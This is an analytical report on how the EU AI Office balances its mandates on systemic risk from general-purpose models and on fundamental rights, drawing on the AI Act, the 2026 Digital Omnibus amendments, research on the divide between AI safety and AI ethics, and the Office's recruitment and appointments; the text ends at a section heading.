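# The EU AI Office: one regulator for systemic risk and fundamental rights

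## The AI Office and its two mandates

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that implements and partly enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Its first mandate is to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, where the gravest concern is large-scale danger from the most capable models, called "systemic risk" in the Act. Its second is to support the application of the rest of the Act, much of which exists to protect people's fundamental rights, for example against discrimination by software. *European AI Office*, the Commission's public page about the Office, describes both mandates and says the Office plays a key role in "guaranteeing the health, safety and fundamental rights of people".

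That arrangement does not determine whether the same officials handle both kinds of risk or each kind has its own staff, advisers and paperwork.

### What the Act regulates

The law firm CMS (2024) described the Act as the world's first comprehensive law on AI. It applies in all 27 member states and mostly sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems, which are those with uses the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring, credit or policing. Most other uses carry light duties or none.

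Sorting by use works badly for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The same model may draft emails in one product and screen job applicants in another, and its developer may not know about either. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no rules for such models. The final Act added them and places them on the provider, roughly the company that develops the model and brings it to market. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to models of that class.

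When people talk about systemic risk, they usually have in mind harms like a chatbot helping someone with little training in hacking break into a hospital's computers, by finding the weak spot and writing the code. The hospital can patch its software, but every other possible target must do the same, and the chatbot will help the next person too. The model's developer is in the best position to stop this at the source.

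Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. In an everyday case, an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software learned from the firm's past hires, who were mostly men, and it scores women lower. The harm involves no attacker and falls on one applicant at a time. She probably never finds out, and proving it requires comparing the scores of a great many applicants.

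The two kinds of harm overlap more than these examples suggest. The legal definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. If a thousand employers use ranking tools built on the same general-purpose model, a bias in that model may also look like a large-scale risk, though it is less clear whether a given bias would meet the legal definition. An office with both mandates could therefore treat some systemic risks and rights harms as a single problem.

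As CMS explains, the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on the market, oversee most other AI systems. They would normally be responsible for an employer's ranking tool, while the Office mostly coordinates and writes guidance.

### How the Commission set up the Office

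The European Commission created the Office before the Act was law. The EU's legislators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) followed so that preparations could begin at once. The decision took effect on 21 February. Kroet's (2024) Euronews article, *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*, reported that on 29 May the Commission named Sioli, an EU official since 1997, as head of the Office, with the new units to start on 16 June. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the wiki page *European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

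Unlike an independent EU agency such as the European Medicines Agency, the AI Office has no legal personality, management board or budget of its own. Article 1 of the decision makes it part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission's digital department, and it works under that department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal processes. To set it up, the Commission reorganised Directorate A, which Sioli already ran, and recruited more people into it. The Commission also issues the fines when providers break the general-purpose rules.

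Because it is part of DG CONNECT, the Office also has a task beyond its two mandates. Article 2 of the decision requires it to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and to contribute to the EU's competitiveness and economic growth. The Office therefore has to weigh promoting AI against both kinds of risk. It is possible that the duty to promote AI, rather than rivalry between systemic risk and fundamental rights, explains some of what the Office does or leaves undone.

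The wording of the decision gives slightly more emphasis to general-purpose models. Systemic risks appear in the first task listed in Article 3, developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models. Fundamental rights appear only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the nine articles. This is weak evidence, since the Office's overall purpose is to implement an Act that protects those rights throughout. A later task in Article 3 joins the two mandates by having the Office support the rules on prohibited practices and high-risk systems, "in particular" where somebody has integrated a general-purpose model into a high-risk system. This would cover something like the employer's ranking tool.

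### Two research communities

The combination is interesting mainly because AI safety, the study of catastrophic risk from AI, and AI ethics, the study of discrimination, privacy and accountability, have mostly had different researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s. Safety research began with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as humans intend, and drew on philosophical writing about AI as a threat to human existence. Ethics research gained momentum when algorithms already in use began to do visible harm.

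AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each researcher as safety or ethics by the keywords in their papers, and mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

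Co-authorship figures do not capture reading or influence, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, about half (2,328) had work that matched keywords from both fields. Many researchers' work therefore touches both subjects, even if only by keyword, so a regulator that wanted staff who know both would have candidates.

The distance between the two fields looks greater in the content of their papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to score 3,555 papers on how much they engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own, then checked a subset by hand. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement". That is probably an upper bound on real estrangement, because a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss another field. The vocabularies also differ.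 Disparity, injustice and lack of recourse (having no way to challenge a decision) appear almost only in the ethics papers, while catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks appear almost only in the safety papers.

AI safety and AI ethics research also rely on different evidence. In *Whose Safety?*, an openly critical study of AI safety, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. Silva reports that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and about 1% used data from human participants, compared with 69% and 10% of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, but part of this gap comes from Silva's definitions. Silva defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, and did not count catastrophic risk alone as a social harm. The difference in methods is better evidence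 of a divide between the fields because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

A regulator's evaluators can test whether a chatbot helps hackers by attacking the model in a laboratory and counting the successes. They usually need an employer's records to find out whether a ranking tool disadvantages women. Someone trained in the first kind of work will not necessarily know how to do the second, or think of it as evidence. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, and found that those with technical backgrounds tended to value research with human subjects less and to collaborate across disciplines less. The study recruited mainly through a conference that brings both fields together, so the gap may be larger among researchers in general.

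The AI safety community also has separate sources of training and funding. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the community formed through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes training programmes outside the universities, such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. It also describes a circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among its top concerns. One of those donors, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers working on the transition to very powerful AI.

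Funding for the rights side in Europe is smaller and goes largely to campaigning and legal groups. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that the pooled fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020 to organisations working on issues such as discrimination and biometric surveillance. In *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart*, the fund announced ten grants of up to €60,000 each for work on how the AI Act is put into practice. The sums are not directly comparable, because one is a single funder's worldwide spending and the other is a European pool, but they suggest that the two sides reach a regulator with different resources and through different kinds of organisation.

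Silva points out that leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must add safeguards, converge on a short list of dangers that includes offensive cyber operations. Most, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, do not require added safeguards for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in areas such as employment.

All of this evidence concerns researchers and companies. The AI Office also employs lawyers, economists and career officials who belong to neither camp, so it won't necessarily be split the same way. But it needs technical expertise, and the groups that can supply it are largely separate.

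### Four tests of "blended" or "separated"

The AI Office blends its two mandates where the same people, advice, documents or cases deal with both kinds of risk, and separates them where different ones do. Housing both mandates in one office doesn't show which is happening. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups share a venue and divide the labour (one takes fairness, the other alignment) without working out how the pieces interact. They contrast this with "critical bridging", in which the groups define problems and design evaluations together. An office could do either. Separation is not in itself a failure, since specialists may do each job better, but it makes problems involving both kinds of risk, like the biased model inside a thousand ranking tools, harder to handle.

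Four kinds of evidence bear on which of the two the Office has done.

- Who is hired. Vacancy notices and appointments reveal what skills the Office looked for, and whether it looked for both kinds in the same unit or the same person. They cannot show what people do once they arrive. They also miss the officials who moved over from elsewhere in the Commission, and a background in "AI safety" tells less than it seems to: in Silva's count only 28 of 2,182 safety papers dealt with control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk.
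- Who advises. The main bodies are the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts on general-purpose models, and the Advisory Forum, which brings in industry, civil society and academia. Their membership shows what expertise is within easy reach. It does not show whose advice the Office follows. A panel with a legal remit for general-purpose models will also tilt towards people who study them, whatever the Office would have preferred.
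- What the rules say. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models and the Commission's guidelines are public, so anyone can check whether a provider must assess discrimination with the same rigour as cyberattacks. But a text can name a risk and attach hardly any duty to it, and even a strict duty may go unenforced. Outside experts and lobbying also shape such documents, so the wording is imperfect evidence of what the Office itself wanted.
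- Which cases are pursued. This test comes closest to conduct, because a case uses up staff time and political capital. An investigation of one model for both its cyber capabilities and its biases would be strong evidence of blending. The trouble is that the enforcement record is only months long and much of the work is confidential. The absence of discrimination cases would also prove little on its own, because the law sends most of them to national authorities. The fair comparison is with cases the Office could have brought: those about general-purpose models, and about systems that a provider built on its own model.

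## What the AI Act assigns to the AI Office

The AI Act determines much of what the AI Office's staff work on, regardless of the Office's preferences. EU legislators included fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk, so the Office's mandates on the two overlap. The overlap is limited because legislators left most rights cases to other authorities.

### Rights in the definition of systemic risk

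Article 3(65) defines systemic risk. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a risk has to meet three conditions:

1. It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
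3. It can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Fundamental rights have the same standing in that list as public security, so a provider can't dismiss discrimination as a matter for another part of the Act.

Discrimination easily spreads through the value chain, for example when a thousand ranking tools are built on one biased model. The condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is harder to meet. Help with cyberattacks probably meets it, because weaker models are much worse at writing attack code. But small and old models also have biases, so a provider's lawyers could argue that bias isn't specific to the most capable ones. Against this, one could argue that employers only hand screening to a model once it is good enough, so the amount of discrimination does depend on capability. Both readings are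 possible, and the Commission's practice or a court judgment would have to settle the matter.

In its questions and answers about the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks more loosely, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time or from other models with an equivalent impact. By that description, a bias in a leading model would count as a systemic risk if it harmed enough people.

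### Which models, and what their providers must do

Article 51 determines which models count as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists two ways for a model to qualify, one of which is to have high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has these if its training used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*.

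The other way is a decision by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The Commission must consider criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

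Training compute measures a model's size, which gives some indication of whether it can find software vulnerabilities but very little of whether it will treat women worse than men. A mid-sized model that discriminates and has tens of millions of users would qualify as a systemic-risk model only if the Commission chose to designate it, most plausibly because of its user numbers.

Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, and activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists the main ones. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against attack.

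These duties all cover fundamental rights because they refer to systemic risks, which are defined to include risks to rights. The definition of a serious incident is broader and includes any infringement of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of victims. In practice, a developer will rarely learn that an employer using its model has unfairly rejected women, so it will have little to report.

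### Who enforces what

Article 88 makes the Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose models. The Commission supervises them through the AI Office, and under Article 3(47) every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission.

Articles 89 to 94 set out the Office's powers over model providers. Article 89 allows the Office to take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance, which CMS reads as going beyond ordinary market surveillance. The Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a provider to reduce a risk or ultimately to withdraw the model. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

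These powers apply to every kind of systemic risk, so the same officials could test a model for both hacking skills and bias under the same article.

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers of the rules for AI systems (the finished products), including the bans in Article 5. Under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to one of these authorities. For models, the Act gives a formal right of complaint only to companies that build on them, so a rejected job applicant, for example, has no such right against a model's developer.

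The exception for systems that a provider builds on its own model is in Article 75, which the legislators rewrote in 2026.

### The fundamental-rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system (the deployer), not the company that made it. The deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, whom the system will affect and how it might harm them. The assessment must also explain who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

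Only some deployers have to carry out this assessment. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do so for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. So must anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. For example, a city council that buys a hiring tool must carry out an assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool need not.

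The AI Act tasks the AI Office with writing a template questionnaire. Since the 2026 amendments, deployers can also reuse parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky processing.

The model's developer assesses systemic risk and answers to the AI Office, while the council assesses the hiring tool and reports to a national authority. The two assessments may concern the same bias, but nobody is required to compare them.

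### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in November 2025, and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

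The adopted text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the AI Office exclusively competent for two groups of AI systems:

- Systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both.
- Systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, as defined in the EU's Digital Services Act.

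The Office supervises the providers of these systems, and also deployers that belong to the same group. Other deployers stay under national authorities.

National authorities still supervise some systems in the first group: AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reads these exceptions the same way. They do not cover hiring or education. If the developer of a large language model sells its own recruitment software, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of that software under the Act, and a case about it would mostly concern discrimination.

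The Office also gained stronger powers over these systems. In 2024 CMS pointed out that the Office lacked the specific investigative tools the Commission has under the EU's digital competition and platform laws. New Articles 75a to 75d supply many of them. Inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can order a company to give access to its system and explain it, make the company's promises legally binding, and impose daily penalties until it complies. If a national authority asks the Office to look into one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

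The legislators did not change Articles 88 to 94, so the Office still cannot search a company's premises when it investigates a model for systemic risk. It can now do so if the company sells biased hiring software built on its own model. Fines can reach 7% of a company's turnover for breaking one of the Article 5 bans, and 3% for breaking the rules for models. On paper, the Office's strongest powers apply to AI systems, where most rights cases arise.

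The Omnibus also requires that the Office have adequate resources, and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise". The recitals don't mention expertise in fundamental rights, though the phrase is broad enough to include it.

The two kinds of work can overlap closely. Enforcing a new ban that protects dignity and privacy, for example, needs people with a safety evaluator's skills. From 2 December 2026, Article 5 prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for that purpose, and also a general image generator if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The recitals' examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting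 abuse. Developers use the same techniques to stop a chatbot from helping hackers, and an official would check them in much the same way, by trying to get round them.

One smaller amendment could make bias easier to find. Checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently may require data about ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally restricts. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council of the EU extended this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems and models, but specified that it does not oblige them to look for bias.

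### One biased chatbot, two routes

Suppose a company trains a model with three times the threshold amount of computation and offers it to the public as a chatbot, and that the model rates CVs lower when the applicant's name sounds Turkish or Nigerian.

If the case is treated as one about a model with systemic risk, it starts with the developer, which has to assess systemic risks under Article 55. Large-scale discrimination may be one of them. If the developer missed or ignored the bias, only the AI Office can enforce the rules. The Office might act on its own initiative, after an alert from the Scientific Panel, or after a complaint from a company that builds on the model. It could test the model on thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical apart from the name, without needing any employer's records. It would then have to show that the bias is specific to high-impact capabilities, which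 the developer would surely contest. If the Office prevailed, it could ask for a fix to the model, which would help with every product built on it. The Commission could impose a fine.

Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on the same model. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so once the high-risk duties apply, the firm will have to examine its data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight. These duties will apply without anyone having to prove that the model has high-impact capabilities. The national market surveillance authority supervises both the firm and the employer that uses the tool. It can order the firm to correct the tool or take it off the market, but it can't order the model's developer to change the model. If the fault came from the model, other firms' tools would keep it until their own supervisors noticed.

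The Act connects the two routes. Under Article 75(3), a national authority that can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Under Article 88, the authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. National bodies that protect rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. Whether any of these requests leads to a joint case depends on the officials who receive them.

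If the model's developer also sells the hiring tool, the AI Office supervises both. The Act allows it to examine the model and the tool together, or to give one to its AI Safety unit and the other to its Regulation and Compliance unit.

In the messiest and perhaps most common version, a manager pastes CVs into the chatbot and asks for a ranking. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring system in this way may become the provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to cooperate and share technical information, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do this.

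### Do the rights rules start later?

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the dates only partly support the conclusion that the protection of rights now lags behind the control of systemic risk. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the dates up to August 2025, and RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the start of fines for model providers. Most of the other dates come from the Omnibus.

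| Date | General-purpose models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | | First bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties, including Article 55 | General rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers and fines | Transparency duties, with a short grace period for labelling |
| 2 December 2026 | | Bans on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material |
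| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before August 2025 | |
| 2 December 2027 | | Duties for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, including Article 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Under the original timetable, the Commission's powers over models and the duties for hiring tools would both have begun on 2 August 2026. They are now 16 months apart. The gap may be longer for individual tools, because a hiring tool already on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

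The inference does not hold for other parts of the Act, though. Its bans came first, six months before any duty on models, and several protect rights directly, including a ban on most software that infers employees' emotions at work. Since August 2025, model providers have also had to consider rights as part of systemic risk. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, where the main concern is often physical safety, start last. According to the recitals, the high-risk rules were postponed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. So it is more accurate to say that the rules for high-risk systems start later than the rules for models. People judged by hiring, credit and policing systems still lose most from the delay, because the postponed rules contain the Act's most detailed protections against discrimination.

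The AI Office can currently enforce the bans and transparency duties against a developer's own hiring tool, but it can't enforce the duties on bias in the tool's data until December 2027. A lack of high-risk cases before then is therefore not a sign of neglect. The postponement does little to explain the Office's early recruitment, because until the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the Office had to plan for both sets of duties to be enforceable in August 2026.

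## Whom the AI Office recruited

The AI Office therefore had good reason to recruit for both mandates from the start, but the Commission advertised mostly for people who can test AI models and for lawyers who know EU digital law. Its job notices mention fundamental rights only a few times, and never as a requirement.

### Six units and two advisers

The European Commission's page on the Office lists six units and two advisers. Two units handle most of the enforcement. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A.2) works to apply the Act consistently across the EU. The AI Safety unit (A.3) covers the most capable general-purpose models. EUbusiness described the unit's job as identifying these models' systemic risks, finding ways to reduce them, and working out how to evaluate and test the models.

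The other four units mostly fund or promote AI:

- Excellence in AI and Robotics pays for research and development.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy, follows investment and encourages businesses to adopt AI.
- AI for Societal Good runs international projects in areas such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- AI in Health and Life Sciences, which the Commission added later, covers policy and investment in areas such as genomic data and medical imaging, according to the European Cancer Organisation's *Saila Rinne*.

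The lead scientific adviser guides the Office's scientific work on general-purpose models, and the second adviser covers international affairs.

No unit has fundamental rights in its title, but A.2's work includes the bans and the high-risk rules, which contain most of the Act's protections for rights. On paper, systemic risk belongs to a separate unit, A.3.

The two units probably still work on some of the same cases. The structure the Commission announced in May 2024 gave A.2 a part in investigations and sanctions, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) named the head of A.2 as the contact person for a job that included supervising general-purpose models.

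### The job notices

In its first call for applicants, in March 2024, the Commission sought technology specialists to oversee general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, summarised the call on its website, artificialintelligenceact.eu. Applicants needed a master's degree in computing, engineering or another relevant field and at least a year of technical work, for instance as a research scientist or data engineer. The list of helpful extras began with experience in evaluating models, including alignment and red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It also included knowledge of EU policy, regulation, auditing and law.

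The summary contains nothing about rights, discrimination or research with human participants. The institute may have coloured its description of the job, which refers to dangerous model behaviours, but the list of skills is probably the Commission's own, because several items appear almost word for word in a call the Commission published in 2026.

The narrow focus has a fairly innocent explanation. The duties of model providers were due to apply a year before those for high-risk systems, and the Commission already employed the officials who had drafted the Act but probably had few people who could test a large language model.

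In May 2024 the Commission asked national governments to lend it 20 national experts: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists. Charalambous (2024), the head of a recruitment unit in the Commission's human resources department, sent the request to the member states' missions in Brussels. The experts stay on their home employer's payroll and work in Brussels for a year at first, with extensions of up to four years.

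The European Commission wanted candidates for the policy posts to have experience of EU digital and AI policy, and of international cooperation or innovation policy. It counted economic analysis and market monitoring as assets. The notice does not mention fundamental rights, and the closest it comes is a line about the "ethical and responsible development of AI".

The eligibility rules may also have narrowed the field. Candidates had to work for a national, regional or local administration or for an intergovernmental organisation, and the Commission could accept people from agencies, regulatory institutes and universities only as an exception. Equality bodies and data protection authorities may well fall into the second group, so some rights specialists in public service would have needed an exception. Most university researchers who work on AI safety would also have needed one.

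One post was for a policy officer in San Francisco, close to several of the largest AI developers. The officer would support the Office's oversight and monitor how providers and deployers of generative AI comply, according to the European Commission's *Job Description Form* (2024).

Calls for legal and policy officers followed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described the calls as a search for "social science profiles". Legal officers needed a master's degree in law and at least three years' experience in EU digital legislation, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024). Experience with technical standards, market surveillance, data protection or consumer protection was an asset, especially in high-risk sectors.

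Human rights law appears once in the December notice for legal officers. One of the seven tasks was to advise on international law, including human rights law and international cooperation. This looks more like work on treaties than on discrimination cases, since the Office also helps carry out international agreements on AI.

By July 2026 the Commission was much more specific about the skills it wanted. Its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised about 40 enforcement posts for 2027 in A.2 and A.3, for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The technology specialists were divided into ten groups, including the first three in this table.

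| Profile | What the Commission listed | Where rights come in |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety specialist | Model evaluation, red teaming, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), jailbreaking, risk management | Not listed |
| Sociotechnical specialist | Applied or social science; experiments and surveys on AI's risks and benefits for society; experience with AI systems already in use | Not listed, though risks to society could include discrimination |
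| Risk-area specialist | Expertise in at least one of: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber, harmful manipulation, other risks | Fundamental rights are among the other risks |
| Legal officer | Experience of EU digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on compliance work | Data protection law is an asset; fundamental-rights and equality law are not listed |

In the risk-area profile, the Commission named four dangers, then added "other risks" to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The second list follows the Act's definition of systemic risk. Candidates need expertise in only one area, so someone who studies discrimination would qualify, but the Commission could also fill every such post with experts in weapons and hacking.

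The sociotechnical profile is better evidence of blending. Social scientists who run surveys and experiments produce evidence of a kind that Silva found to be rare in safety research. They could study what recruiters do with a ranking tool's scores, which red teaming would not reveal. The Commission advertised the post in the same call as the safety specialist posts, and for the same two units. Nothing similar appears in the summary of the March 2024 call.

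Legal officers needed at least two years' relevant experience with a master's degree, or three with a bachelor's. They could have gained it in an authority or by advising companies. The fields listed as assets were market surveillance, procedural rights, competition law, data protection law, cybersecurity law and any other relevant field, particularly the high-risk sectors. Competition law, cybersecurity law and procedural rights have been added since December 2024, while consumer protection and the task involving human rights law have been dropped. "Procedural rights" most likely means the rights of companies under investigation.

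Rights are still partly covered without equality law, because data protection is itself a right under the EU Charter, and an equality lawyer could apply under the catch-all for other relevant fields. But the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a separate notice for one legal officer in A.2, also omits equality law. A.2 is the unit that leads on most of the Act's rights rules.

By then Parliament had approved the Omnibus, so the lawyers the Commission was recruiting might have to handle a case about a developer's own hiring software. Yet the Commission did not list discrimination law even as an advantage.

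One could defend the choice because an investigation needs people who can gather evidence, meet deadlines and write a decision that holds up in court, and those skills are common in competition and product safety work. A team with such people could borrow an equality specialist from elsewhere in the Commission, but only if somebody noticed that it needed one.

In both 2026 notices, the Commission also described the Office's work as including the protection of health and fundamental rights. In the 2024 notices, it described the Office at length without using that phrase. The Commission changed how it presents the Office to applicants, but this may not have affected the choice of candidates.

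Job notices for the AI Office do not show whom it hired. In the 2026 call, the Commission left the job title open and also invited technologists with a "complementary mix" of skills to apply. A recruit hired for red teaming may have a second degree in human rights, and a lawyer hired for competition experience may have spent years on discrimination cases.

### The appointments

The Commission mostly chose the Office's leaders from its own staff, starting with Sioli. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) listed the other heads: Kilian Gross for A.2, Cécile Huet for robotics, Martin Bailey for societal good and Malgorzata Nikowska for innovation. Saila Rinne, who leads the later health unit, has worked at the Commission for more than 25 years.

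Gross is the most important recruit for the Office's work on fundamental rights. According to ZEW's *CV of Kilian Gross*, he became head of unit A.2 in January 2020. His unit drafted the Commission's white paper on AI and then proposed the legal framework that became the AI Act. The regulatory unit therefore started with a head who had overseen the drafting of the high-risk rules, including their protections against discrimination. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so the Office had more reason to look outside the Commission for people who understood such models.

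The AI Safety unit hired from outside the Commission. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in autumn 2025, named three recruits. Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, was the unit's first member of staff. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Commission also recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, but Transformer did not describe their backgrounds.

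The unit had no permanent head for a year and a half. In June 2024, Table.Media's *Executive Moves* relayed a report that Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, would take the post. He did not, and Sioli ran the unit herself in the meantime, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico's reporting.

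Bertuzzi (2025) broke the news of the eventual appointment in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* on 19 December 2025. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. According to tportal, he had worked on telecoms, roaming charges and EU funding for technology, and he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. The Commission chose an experienced official to lead a unit with many technical specialists, which suggests that it valued knowledge of the institution in the unit's head and technical expertise in its staff.

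The search for a lead scientific adviser took longer still. The vacancy closed on 13 December 2024. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) put the basic salary at about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, so low pay is a weaker explanation for the delay than it is for junior posts. The adviser was to focus on testing and evaluating general-purpose models, working closely with the AI Safety unit.

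Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (May 2025) that the Commission had received dozens of applications for the post and would prefer a European. The Commission had recent reason to be careful about nationality, because in 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition, and she withdrew after politicians including the French president objected.

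By the end of July 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Advisor. His name also appears on the list of the Scientific Panel. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes him as Professor of Verification and Control. Verification means proving mathematically that a system will behave as its designers specified, and Abate works on systems whose behaviour is partly random, such as autonomous vehicles or robots. His field is much closer to AI safety than to research on discrimination. The job description emphasised testing models, which made the choice of someone from such a field likely.

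Nobody seems to have published equally detailed information about a recruit with a background in fundamental rights, equality law or AI ethics. This may be a gap in reporting rather than in recruitment, since little is public about A.2's lawyers and policy officers. Transformer covers AI, and its article disclosed that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute. Its reporters had more reason to ask about safety researchers than about equality lawyers. Lawyers inside a ministry or the Commission also tend to be less well known than researchers who publish papers.

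The known appointments show that the Office sought and hired specialists in AI safety, but not how many rights specialists work there. The Commission could settle the question by publishing the professional backgrounds of A.2's staff, as it has done in outline for A.3.

At least two members of the Office's staff left for the UK institute in 2025, according to Transformer, which relied on their LinkedIn profiles. Bertuzzi mentioned another departure in December 2025 that would lead to further changes at the top.

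### How many people work in each unit

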